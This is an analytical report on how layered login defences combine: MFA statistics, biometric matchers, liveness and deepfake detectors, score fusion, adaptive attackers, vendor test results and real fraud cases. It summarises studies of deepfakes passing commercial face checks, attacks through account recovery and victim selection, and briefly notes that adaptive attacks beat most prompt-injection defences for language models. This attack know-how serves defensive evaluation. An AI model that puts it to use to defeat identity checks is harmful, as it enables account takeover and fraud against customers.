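Microsoft's *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists examined the logs of a sample and decided which accounts attackers had taken over. They found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without.

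The specialists could review only some accounts, so Meyer and colleagues estimated the total. They drew a random sample of all accounts in each group, measured the proportion π that also belonged to the reviewed set, and divided:

estimated takeovers = takeovers found / π

| | Takeovers found | Estimated takeovers | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
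| Without MFA | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

Much of that figure depends on π. The reviewers found ten times as many takeovers among accounts without MFA as among accounts with it. Multiplying the counts by roughly 466 for accounts without MFA and 39 for accounts with it raised that ratio to about 119. The two groups were of similar size, so if the reviewers had covered both equally well, the same counts would imply a reduction of roughly 90%. The comparison is also observational, and organisations that switch on MFA may take better care of their accounts in other ways.

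A second analysis in the same study avoids both problems. Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, looking at the 30 days before the leaks were discovered. They confirmed that an attacker had used the password in 7,861 accounts with MFA. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attacks and failed to protect about 113 accounts.

| Second factor | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
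| Notification in Microsoft's Authenticator app | 0.97% |
| Code from the Authenticator app | 0.99% |
| Code by text message | 1.66% |
| All | 1.44% |

The app let through about 40% fewer attacks than text messages did, but even text messages stopped more than 98%. Most of these attackers probably tried a leaked password, were asked for a code and moved on to another account. More persistent attackers succeed more often. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, cited by Meyer and colleagues, additional login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

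Newer figures are less informative about how well each type works. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, reports that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That figure depends mainly on which attacks are common. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, citing the same Microsoft research, reports that more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, so a defence that stopped all of those and two-thirds of the rest would reach 99%.

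Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025) splits its results by login method, from passwords and text messages to passkey-style logins. It compares the methods' security properties, ease of use and adoption, but not how often attackers take over the accounts that use them. Okta concludes that phishing-resistant methods can be both safer and easier to use. Berladskyy and Aßmuth's experiments on passkeys show what an attack requires, but not how often attacks happen.

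Records of break-ins suggest that attackers have adapted to codes and notifications. Expert Insights' *Account Takeovers Surge 389% As Cybercrime Hits A 14-Minute Breach Window* reports that account compromises beginning with an email rose from 36.9% of the security company eSentire's cases in 2024 to 54.8% in 2025. Rented phishing kits, which their makers keep updating to get past MFA, accounted for nearly two-thirds of these compromises in 2025, or about a third of all eSentire's cases that year. These are shares of one company's cases, so they don't show what fraction of accounts with MFA were compromised, but they suggest that the 2022 failure rates for codes and notifications may now be underestimates.

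None of this evidence concerns biometric spoofing. In the Microsoft study, the attacker had a password, and the second factors were codes and notifications. An attack with a leaked password is still a fair analogy for an attack with a fake face, since in both cases the attacker has one factor and still needs the other.

The analogy probably overstates how well MFA works, though. Criminals try millions of leaked passwords and give up easily, while someone who has faked one customer's face has chosen a target and will put more effort into the remaining factor. For such an attacker, Google's 76% from 2019 is a better starting estimate than Microsoft's 98.56%. A passkey should protect a customer better than either figure suggests, unless the account has an easier way in, such as recovery. Meyer and colleagues do not separate accounts lost at login from accounts lost through recovery, so their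 study cannot show how often attackers use recovery instead.

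## How the protection of several layers combines

A login that compares a face with the customer's template, checks that the face is live and then asks for a passkey has three layers, and an attacker with a false face has to pass all three. The chance of doing so is

P(all three) = P(matcher) × P(detector | matcher) × P(second factor | matcher and detector)

where the vertical bar means "given that the attacker has already passed". The detector's rate therefore counts only the fakes that the matcher accepts, and the second factor's rate only the attackers who have passed both. It makes no difference which check the system runs first. If the layers fail independently of each other, the conditions drop out and the answer is the product of the three ordinary pass rates.

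### A million accounts

In Paik and Hwang's test on Amazon's face comparison service, five master faces matched 0.143% of the people in LFW at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, while five ordinary strangers' faces matched 0.049%. Suppose an attacker tries the five master faces at each of a million accounts, the detector misses 10% of them, and the second factor fails to stop 1% of the attackers who reach it. Both rates are assumptions, since Paik and Hwang sent image files straight to the matcher, with no detector or second factor.

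| Layers | Accounts opened |
|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 1,430 |
| Matcher and detector | 143 |
| Matcher, detector and independent second factor | about 1 |
| The same three, but a face scan can replace the second factor | 143 |

In the last row, the attacker claims to have lost the phone and so never has to get past the passkey.

The third row depends heavily on the assumed 1%. In Microsoft's study of leaked passwords, 1.44% of attacks got past the second factor, which would leave two accounts open. In Google's 2019 study, 24% of attacks aimed at a particular person succeeded, which would leave 34 open. An attacker who tries the same five faces on every account is probably more like the attackers in Microsoft's study.

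Genuine users also have to pass every layer. If the detector refuses 1% of them, the matcher 2% and the second factor 1%, the share that gets through is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 96.05%. The system refuses the other 3.95%, or about 39,500 of every million genuine logins. For two layers with refusal rates a and b, *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the combined rate as a + b − ab, which is close to a + b when both rates are small.

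Refusals of genuine users roughly add up across layers while the attackers' pass rates multiply, so each new layer stops fewer attackers for each genuine user it refuses. A fourth layer that stopped 90% of the remaining attackers and refused 1% of genuine users would save about one more account and turn away another 9,600 customers in every million logins.

### When layers fail together

Multiplying the rates at which each layer lets fakes through gives the correct combined rate only if the fakes that fool one layer are no more likely than other fakes to fool the next. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 fakes, of which 100 are good and 900 are crude. The matcher accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the crude ones. The detector misses 55% of the good ones and 5% of the crude ones.

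| | Fakes | Pass the matcher | Pass the detector | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 55 | 49.5 |
| Crude | 900 | 90 | 45 | 4.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 100 | 54 |

Of the 1,000 fakes, 54 get past both layers, but multiplying the matcher's overall pass rate of 18% by the detector's 10% predicts only 18. The two layers are independent within each group, so the error comes entirely from mixing good fakes with crude ones.

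A system that requires an input to pass every layer lets through no more fakes than its strictest layer would alone. In the million-account example, this caps the number of opened accounts at 1,430, which is still far above 1.

Kinnunen and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for a matcher and a detector because the two do different jobs. The assumption is also convenient because it lets different organisations build and test the two separately. They tested it on speech from a 2022 challenge by correlating the matcher's scores with the detector's among the fakes. For one pair of systems, the correlation ranged from −0.12 on one attack to 0.47 on another. A positive correlation means the fakes most like the victim also tend to seem the most genuine, so multiplying the two layers' error rates understates the risk.

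The choice of detector mattered even more than the attack. One detector, AASIST, correlated positively with all five matchers tested (0.27 to 0.37), while an older one, RawNet2, correlated negatively with all five (−0.36 to −0.40). A buyer therefore can't assume that multiplying the two layers' pass rates will overestimate the risk. A correlation also doesn't measure how many fakes clear both thresholds, so it is better to count those directly with the IAPAR, the share of attacks that pass both the detector and the matcher.

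Among genuine speakers, the correlations were positive for all fifteen pairs, though mostly small. False rejections by the two checks therefore overlap a little, probably because a poor recording affects both. If the same holds for faces, the 4% above is a slight overestimate.

Laboratory tests can't measure dependence between layers that comes from how a service builds its system. The clearest example is a compromised phone, where malicious software may supply both the false video and the passkey's signature. If we assume that an attacker controls the phones of 1 customer in 10,000, this exposes 100 accounts in a million, compared with about 1 for the master faces. A separate security key would protect more of these accounts than another check on the same phone, which would protect few.

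Layers from **one vendor** can also fail together. If a bank buys its matcher, liveness check and injection detector from the same company, a bad update could weaken all three, and so could an error that returns a pass whenever a server times out. Buying from three companies reduces this risk, but they may all license the same face model. The bank would also have to make the parts work together, and could make mistakes in doing so.

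Detectors trained on the same data are likely to miss the same fakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of fakes would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. Both could well miss the same fakes from a new generator that neither was trained on. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, found that voice cloners needing only very small samples easily passed commercial speaker verification, and that detectors had trouble with unfamiliar synthesis methods. One new cloner might therefore get past the matcher and several detectors at once. The researchers recommend moving towards multi-factor authentication, and a second factor at least fails for reasons other than the sound of a voice.

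Layers that are otherwise independent can fail together if they share a recovery route. If a help desk can enrol a new face and register a new phone in the same call, an attacker can defeat both layers by deceiving one employee.

Every combination of proofs that a system accepts, including those for recovery, gives an attacker another way in. The attacker's overall chance of success is at least the chance through the easiest route and at most the sum of the chances through all routes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexibility Has a Price*, measured this effect for a system that reads face, iris and hand, which allow seven combinations, counting each trait alone. An impostor's chance of success was 1.21% through the weakest combination, but 4.42% when the system accepted all seven. On a second dataset, with face and voice, the increase was much smaller, and there were too few people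 to tell it from chance.

A service needs to keep alternative combinations of checks because some customers have an injury or a broken sensor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues choose the set of combinations that keeps the total risk under a target while still serving people who can't present every trait. They also set a single limit on attempts per account, and every attempt counts toward it, whether it succeeds, fails or is cut short. With a separate limit for each route, an attacker could use up one and move on to the next.

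### Requiring every layer to pass, or merging the scores

If a system requires every layer to pass, each check has its own threshold and one failure ends the login. Other systems combine the evidence from the layers before deciding. *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, a 2025 paper on combining a speaker matcher with a spoofing detector, distinguishes merging their two scores from merging the lists of features used to compute those scores.

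Merging the detector's score with the match score can help honest customers. If a dim room pulls the detector's score just below its threshold, an excellent match could make up for it. But a good fake also achieves an excellent match, which could make up for its low detector score in the same way.

The matcher's and detector's scores are easier to combine on a common scale. Let Lₘ be the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the sample is if it came from the customer than if it came from another living person. Let L_d be the same quantity for the customer against a fake. A fake might have Lₘ = 8, an extremely good match, and L_d = −3, meaning that the sample is about twenty times likelier if it is a fake than if it came from the customer. A system that adds the scores and accepts any sum above 0 would accept this fake, because the sum is 5, while a system that requires each score to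 exceed 0 would reject it because L_d is negative.

The best rule for combining them follows from what each error costs. Recent speech challenges assume that 94.05% of attempts come from the customer, 0.95% from strangers using their own voices and 5% from fakes. They count a wrong acceptance as ten times as costly as a wrong refusal. The expected cost is lowest if the system accepts exactly when

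0.095 × e^(−Lₘ) + 0.5 × e^(−L_d) < 0.9405

For the fake above, the second term alone is about 10, so the system rejects it. Because neither term can fall below zero, the system rejects any sample whose L_d is below about −0.63, however high its match score, and any sample whose Lₘ is below about −2.29, whatever its L_d. The best rule is therefore close to requiring both checks to pass, differing slightly for samples near both limits.

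Experimental results fit this. *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification* (2022) reports a large improvement from rescaling and multiplying the two scores instead of adding them. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, found that a non-linear combination gave better decisions than a weighted sum. They also consider it essential to calibrate the scores first, so that a given score represents the same strength of evidence from either system, as the formula above assumes.

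The shared encoder from the earlier results on cloned speech also multiplies its scores. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* describes this as an AND gate, but the product is much stricter about fake speech than about the wrong speaker. The detector's output runs from 0 to 1, so a confident "fake" brings the product close to 0. A function maps the matcher's cosine to between 0.27 and 0.73, so a stranger with a cosine of 0 gets a factor of 0.50, while a customer with a good match of 0.7 gets 0.67. The threshold has to fall within that narrow gap.

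Merging scores also requires a rule for missing traits. One scheme sets a missing trait's logarithm to zero, so it counts neither for nor against the claimed identity. According to the study of flexible combinations, Murakami and colleagues pointed out that an impostor can then present only the traits that happen to support the claim.

### Faking one trait out of two

In 2009, Rodrigues and colleagues showed that one faked trait could defeat a biometric system that merges scores from several traits, since a high score for a fake fingerprint can outweigh a low score for the attacker's own face. Systems that read several traits had once seemed inherently safer, because an attacker would have to fake all of them. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) recounts how that view changed. Rodrigues and colleagues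 made no fakes, however. They assumed that a fake would score exactly as the genuine trait does, and drew its scores from those of genuine users.

Biggio and colleagues checked this assumption with fakes that people had actually made, from gelatin and latex fingers to printed photographs and masks. Most scored somewhere between a stranger and the genuine person. They described a fake's score as

S_fake = α × S_genuine + (1 − α) × S_stranger

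where α varies from fake to fake. The 2009 assumption amounts to α = 1. On average α was 0.08 for the weakest group of false fingerprints and 0.40 for the strongest. For faces it ranged from 0.38, for masks and for photographs taken without the victim's cooperation, to 0.91 for one set of photographs taken with it.

They then paired fingerprints from one public collection with faces from another to create artificial users, and set each rule to refuse 2% of genuine users. The attacker faked one trait and presented their own for the other.

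| Rule for merging | Strangers accepted | Fake fingerprint accepted | Fake face accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Multiply the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Take the lower score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Rule designed for fakes with α = 1 | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Rule trained on simulated fakes with more realistic α | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The figures varied a lot between runs (by about 14 percentage points for false fingerprints under simple addition), so small differences mean little. But a single fake clearly succeeded often. The rule that assumed the worst case accepted about twice as many false fingerprints as simple addition did, so planning for perfect fakes made the system less secure against actual fakes.

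Taking the lower score amounts to requiring both traits to pass at the same threshold, and it did worst against false fingerprints. The shared threshold caused this, so the result is not evidence against requiring every layer to pass. Genuine users often had one low score, so refusing only 2% of them meant lowering the threshold for both traits, which let even strangers in 3.8% of the time.

If each matcher instead has its own threshold, and the face matcher's is set at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an attacker with a perfect false fingerprint and their own face succeeds in at most 0.01% of tries. The face matcher in this experiment would probably have rejected too many genuine users at that threshold. The threshold is practical now, at least for good frontal pictures, where ElasticFace rejects 0.3% of genuine pairs.

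Learned models also weaken the case against the 2009 assumption. The 2016 fakes were physical copies that lost some likeness in the making, but a face rebuilt from a template or from a matcher's scores is optimised to match. It can pass even a strict threshold, as in Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon's service. If an attacker can inject such a file, a designer can sensibly start with α close to 1. The attacker may also be able to fake both traits if one video call supplies the face and the voice.

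### Scoring the matcher and the detector together

Separate error rates don't show which matcher and detector work best together. Kinnunen and colleagues compared pairs by their joint error rate, measured at the thresholds where a system refuses customers, accepts strangers and accepts fakes equally often. AASIST was the best detector on its own, with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.65%, and had a joint error rate of 1.18% when paired with one good matcher. A detector with a higher EER, 1.08%, had a lower joint error rate, 0.95%, with the same matcher.

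Speech researchers have had a joint measure since *t-DCF* (2018), which puts a cost on the errors of a detector and a matcher working in sequence. It multiplies their separate error rates as if they were independent, and it needs a score from each. Neither condition suits a network that produces one merged score. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a measure that counts the final decisions instead. With the challenges' costs it is

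a-DCF = 0.9405 × (customers refused) + 0.095 × (strangers accepted) + 0.5 × (fakes accepted)

Each bracketed term is a share between 0 and 1. Evaluations usually divide the result by 0.595, the value for a system that accepts everyone, so that a useless system scores 1. The measure is calculated from the decisions of the whole system, so it doesn't require the layers' errors to be independent. A bank that sees far fewer fakes than the challenges assume should use its own weights.

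Shim and colleagues also advise against the common practice of reporting a single EER for strangers and fakes combined. Suppose a system accepts 1% of strangers and 20% of fakes. Its combined false acceptance rate is 10.5% if the test set has equal numbers of each, but 18.1% if it has nine fakes for every stranger.

The results published in 2026 depend heavily on the test data. The shared encoder did best on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrities' speech recorded in everyday conditions, with fakes from 23 synthesisers. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to WildSpoof, a challenge on the same task, in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM Tasks*. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes another entry, which combined several models.

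| System | Test data | a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained for both jobs | SpoofCeleb | 0.230 |
| Separate detector and matcher in sequence | SpoofCeleb | 0.047 |
| Shared encoder, separate heads | SpoofCeleb | 0.038 |
| Shared encoder, separate heads | ASVspoof 5 | 0.092 |
| Kurnaz and colleagues | WildSpoof, progress set | 0.052 |
| Kurnaz and colleagues | WildSpoof, final set | 0.216 |
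| Ensemble of several models | WildSpoof | 0.202 |

The cost score of Kurnaz and colleagues' system rose fourfold between the set used during the contest and the final one. A buyer should expect a similar rise when a system processes recordings unlike those its makers tuned it on. The shared encoder's cost score also more than doubled from SpoofCeleb to ASVspoof 5, which includes adversarially altered fakes and compressed recordings. Its matcher and detector share one 600-million-parameter network, which saves memory, although the system must still run the network once for each. A distortion that the network handles badly could also impair both at once, which its designers did not measure.

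Some of these costs also assume the best possible threshold. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that, on the hardest of nine cloning attacks, conventional score fusion had a cost of 0.467 with the ideal threshold and 0.620 with one fixed beforehand. Fixing the threshold made little difference to a fusion trained directly on the joint cost, which scored 0.368 with the ideal threshold and 0.370 with the fixed one.

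On an easier attack, the trained fusion cut the equal error rate between customers and fakes from 3.6% to 1.9%, but its joint cost with the ideal threshold rose from 0.083 to 0.150, presumably because it refused more customers or accepted more strangers. Someone comparing only the fake-detection figures would have chosen the system with the higher joint cost.

Kinnunen and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers on other biometrics had not adopted the joint cost. A bank testing a face login can still calculate it from how many customers the complete system refuses, how many strangers it accepts and how many fakes it accepts.

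## How layered systems fare against attackers who adapt

The joint error rates in the speech challenges come from a fixed collection of fakes. Someone attacking a real bank can see what the bank refused and try something else. How far they can adapt depends on their access:

- An *informed* attacker knows that a defence exists, perhaps from the bank's privacy notice or a vendor's press release, and chooses a kind of fake to suit it.
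- A *probing* attacker can also submit inputs, see which ones pass, and so learn which defences are switched on and how strict they are.
- An *optimising* attacker has a copy of the system, or of something like it, and can search by computer for one input that satisfies every layer.

A fixed test can imitate an informed attacker fairly well, because the laboratory can include the fakes that attacker would choose. It is a poor guide to probing and optimising attackers, because it measures the average share of fakes that pass, and these attackers need only one. Suppose a detector misses a random 1% of a generator's fakes. An attacker who can submit 300 different fakes has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then make more like it. An optimising attacker searches directly for fakes that pass, so even a detector that misses only one in a million on a fixed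 test may be little obstacle.

Attempt limits make it harder to probe a customer's account. They help less if the attacker opens their own account and tests fakes of their own face there. The attacker learns little about the matcher that would work against a customer, but the liveness check is probably the same for everyone, so what they learn about it would carry over.

### Combining weak detectors

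Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem with *adversarial examples*, pictures changed slightly so that a neural network misreads them. Many teams built detectors for them, but attackers who knew about a detector usually beat it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak detectors would make a strong defence together. They studied two defences whose inventors had chosen the parts to complement each other, and one that combined three detectors from separate teams. An attacker who took the whole defence into account could fool each one with small changes to the picture.

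With three detectors, the attacker has to find a picture x′ close to the original that the network misreads and for which

D₁(x′) < τ₁, D₂(x′) < τ₂ and D₃(x′) < τ₃

where each D is a detector's suspicion score and each τ its limit. A search program can add all three scores to the quantity it is trying to reduce, so that one change to the picture may lower them all. If each detector independently misses 10% of fakes, the product rule gives 0.1%, which is right for a fake that somebody made without regard to the detectors. But 0.1% of all the slightly different versions of one picture is still an enormous number of pictures, and the search moves towards them.

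Later work mostly confirmed this and gave reason not to rely only on inventors' tests of their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, although the inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, which were meant to protect language models from malicious prompts. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

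I would not carry this over to biometric logins wholesale, and two differences matter.

Most of these attackers could look inside the model and calculate which changes would help, which someone attacking a bank usually cannot do. Xu and colleagues rate such optimised noise as an unlikely attack on face checks for this reason, and rate deepfakes and physical fakes as likely ones. However, current face liveness models performed poorly when they tested them against the noise.

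The other difference is that a search needs a score to follow, or at least inputs that come gradually closer to passing. A passkey provides neither, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one. The 2017 result is therefore a reason to doubt three detectors that examine the same video, but not a detector combined with a passkey.

### Six commercial face checks

In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested face checks that six large Chinese technology companies sell to app developers. An app sends the vendor a picture or video, and the vendor runs a liveness check, then a face matcher. Two of the six vendors also ran a deepfake detector between these steps. The study's attacker had one photograph of the victim and no inside knowledge, and used six published deepfake methods to make the fakes.

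Li and colleagues first tested which defences the services actually had. For example, they submitted ordinary videos and then the same videos with the frames in scrambled order. None of the services checked that each frame followed from the last. One vendor advertised that it compared lip movements with the spoken words, but its service accepted videos in which the lips did not move.

On still pictures, the best fakes passed two of the services more often than genuine pictures did, at 78% against 68% and 56% against 42%. The services refuse many genuine pictures because of the lighting or the pose, whereas Li and colleagues made the fakes by putting the victim's face into pictures of other people that the service had already accepted.

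With short silent videos, the best method got past all the checks more than 40% of the time on each of the five services that offered this option, and more than 90% of the time on one of them. Deepfake detection sometimes helped. One method passed a vendor's liveness check almost every time but never passed its deepfake detector. But an attacker can switch methods, and another method passed the same detector about 60% of the time, compared with 37% for real videos. That vendor's full check accepted only a quarter of the genuine videos and still let many fakes through.

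Random prompts added little protection. Several services asked the user to speak some digits, but most did not check whether the lips matched, so a synthetic voice over a moving mouth was enough. One vendor, which Li and colleagues call CW, did check the lips, and its pass rate fell from over 90% to zero. They then recorded a new source video with the right lip movements and found the service at high risk again. Asking for more digits did not help. Where a service asked for head movements in a random order, fakes still passed all its checks up to 80% of the time.

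An attacker can also choose the victim. One service accepted 78% of genuine videos of women and 41% of those of men, with 100 videos in each group, so an attacker with stolen photographs of many people would have reason to start with the women.

Li and colleagues sent most of their fakes straight to the vendors' services, bypassing any check on the camera. Most of the apps they tested that were built on these services were vulnerable too. The vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced a project on deepfake detection. Both generators and detectors have improved since 2022, so the percentages are out of date. The more durable finding is probably that CW's zero disappeared after one change of method.

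### Government tests, one layer at a time

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests identity products and publishes the results without naming the vendors. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an early round with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Six of the liveness checks were *active*, which means the user has to do something, and fifteen were *passive*.

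Four of the 21 products stopped every attack. The median product missed 2% of screens and printouts, and the worst missed 88%. With active checks, the median product accepted 85% of genuine users, and the error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 but 20% for people over 45.

The same round measured the simplest adaptation, in which the attacker picks a victim who resembles them. This requires no software or knowledge of the matcher. Most of the matchers rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time, but impostors from the same demographic group as their target succeeded ten times as often.

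A second test series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, set limits on missed attacks and on refusals of genuine users. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of six active products met the limit for missed attacks, but only one of twelve passive products did. The passive product, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active product from IDEMIA Public Security missed 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active product stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

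Other tracks of the Rally tested the other layers of remote identity proofing. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of sixteen matchers met all the minimum standards. The document checkers did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of the seven products was robust. One met the security target, and a different one met the ease-of-use goal. An attacker who can adapt would therefore forge the document instead of the face.

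In September 2026 DHS extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). This should give a much better picture of how products cope with an informed attacker. But the programme still has separate tracks for documents, selfie matching and attack detection, so a product could do well in its track without the tests showing whether one fake can pass both the matcher and the liveness check.

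### Laboratory tests in which nothing got through

In October 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its WebCapture software had been independently validated against deepfakes and other biometric fraud. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that the software blocked every injection attack by BixeLab, an Australian test laboratory. Other vendors have reported the same result. None of BixeLab's 600 injection attempts against a product from Aware succeeded, according to ID Tech Wire (2026), nor did any of its 48 against one from FaceTec. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics' biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* reports that no injection attack succeeded against that company's product on three platforms.

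A zero over a finite number of tries does not mean that the true pass rate is zero. If an attack passes with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) has a section on applying it to false accept rates. For the 48 attempts on FaceTec's product, the limit is 6.1%. At that rate, an attacker with five independent tries would get in about 27% of the time.

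Aware's 600 attempts give a limit of 0.5% only if the attempts are independent. They combined ten kinds of fake with four injection methods, making 40 pairings, with 15 attempts each if the laboratory spread them evenly. Software often behaves the same way every time, so repeating a pairing may add little information. If the result depends only on the injection method, the 600 attempts amount to four independent trials.

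| What decides the outcome | Independent trials | Highest pass rate the zero allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, on each attempt | 600 | 0.5% |
| The pairing of fake and method | 40 | 7.2% |
| The method alone | 4 | 53% |

Even the last row assumes that the four methods are a random sample of those attackers will use, which is false because a laboratory picks known methods and an attacker looks for one the vendor has overlooked. In another evaluation, BixeLab limited its claim to no successful bypass "within the scope of executed testing", as quoted in Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. BixeLab's letter on FaceTec also explains that its work closely followed the European specification but is not an accredited result, because the American accreditation programme did not yet cover such tests.

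Published scores are also a biased sample, since vendors have little reason to announce failures. Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing* is a rare report that includes the failures that came before the final result. The security firm SocialProof Security attacked Incode's identity checks, and its injection attacks repeatedly succeeded against the web browser version. Incode fixed the faults, and the product passed a second round with no bypasses. This is a good reason to test, but the second result measures how the product handles faults that someone had already found.

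Some testers work more like real attackers. The security company Praetorian spent 200 hours trying to reverse-engineer and bypass FaceTec's software and found no serious fault. iProov (2026) reports that the laboratory Ingenium spent 40 days on its product without getting any injection method to work. These results are better read as estimates of the minimum effort an attack would take than as pass rates. Two hundred hours is five weeks' work for one person, so a criminal of similar skill would probably need longer than that to break the same version. A later version could be easier or harder to break.

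If evaluators can't get past one layer, another can go untested. iProov (2026) describes a two-stage procedure in which evaluators first look for a way to inject anything and, if they find one, send in different fakes. If they don't find one, the test doesn't show how well the product recognises a fake that arrives by another route. CEN's 2026 edition of the European specification also leaves out the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure hardware, so a certificate under it is weak evidence about the hardware keys behind signed capture.

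### The tests side by side

| Test | What the attackers knew | Layers they faced | Attacks changed after refusals? | Attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, silent video | One photo, plus what probing revealed | Liveness and matcher, with a deepfake detector at two services | Yes | Over 40% at every service with the best method |
| Li and colleagues, spoken digits at CW | The same | Liveness, lip check and matcher | Yes | None, then high risk after a change of source video |
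| DHS, early round | Not reported | Liveness | Not reported | None at four products; up to 88% of prints and screens |
| DHS Rally | Not reported | Liveness | Not reported | None for one active product; 1.7% for the best passive one |
| BixeLab on IDEMIA's product | Known injection methods | Injection defences | Not reported | None |
| BixeLab on FaceTec's product | Known injection methods | Injection defences | Not reported | 0 of 48 |
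| BixeLab on Aware's product | Known injection methods | Injection defences | Not reported | 0 of 600 |
| Praetorian on FaceTec's product | What reverse engineering revealed | The vendor's software | Yes | None in 200 hours |
| SocialProof Security on Incode's web version | Not reported | Identity checks in a browser | The vendor changed the product | Repeated successes, then none |

No test in the table combined the face check with a second factor. Li and colleagues' study is the only one to measure how often a fake passed both the detector and the matcher, and its attacks mostly bypassed the camera. The 2026 studies of master faces and of reconstruction from scores attacked matchers that had no liveness check. Rantahalvari and colleagues sensibly propose that a poor motion score should count against a login but a good one should never override a failed face match. They did not test the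 two decisions together. Berladskyy and Aßmuth attacked passkeys without using a fake biometric.

None of these studies attacked the matcher, the detector, the capture path and the second factor at once. To get a figure for the whole chain, someone has to multiply results from different products, years and attackers, and assume that the layers fail independently. A direct test would give one team a budget, a complete copy of a bank's login and recovery process, and permission to change its attack after each refusal. This would be awkward to run because the second factor involves phone companies and help desks, and the bank cannot consent on a phone company's behalf. But a bank could test its own part of the chain this way, using volunteers' accounts.

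### Frauds that met more than one check

Public accounts of real frauds seldom describe every check the criminals passed, but a few are detailed enough to show where the defence failed.

Li and colleagues cite a group of tax scammers who used open-source deepfake tools to get past a government-run face liveness check and issued fake tax invoices worth $76.2 million.

Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, CNN reported in 2024. Deepfakes of the people on the cards fooled face recognition at least 20 times. The cards were genuine, so the document check had no forgery to detect and security depended entirely on face recognition.

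*Deepfake Fraud* (Group-IB, 2024) describes an Indonesian lender whose app had defences against emulators and software that tampers with a running app. Group-IB found more than 1,100 attempts to get loans with AI-altered photographs. The device checks and the face check both failed. Group-IB sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in reporting such cases, but this one fits what the injection tests suggest about checks that trust the phone's own software.

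Group-IB also reported in 2024 on malicious phone apps in Thailand that posed as government services. The apps got victims to record a video of their own face, collected their identity documents and intercepted their text messages. Thai police said the criminals then installed banking apps on their own phones and used the captured faces to pass the banks' checks. One infected phone could therefore supply the face, the document and any texted code, and the attackers got in by setting up the victim's account on a new phone.

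The best-known case involving voices is a 2023 demonstration in which the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account by telephone. The bank's system also asked for his date of birth, which many people other than the customer know.

None of these attackers had to produce a signature from a key that the victim already held. The Hong Kong and Indonesian cases involved new accounts, for which the victim had no key yet, and the Thai banks accepted a new phone on evidence that the criminals had already collected. None of the reports describes a help desk employee letting in someone who used a fake face or voice. In several well-known break-ins, callers did persuade help desk staff to let them in, but they faced no biometric check.

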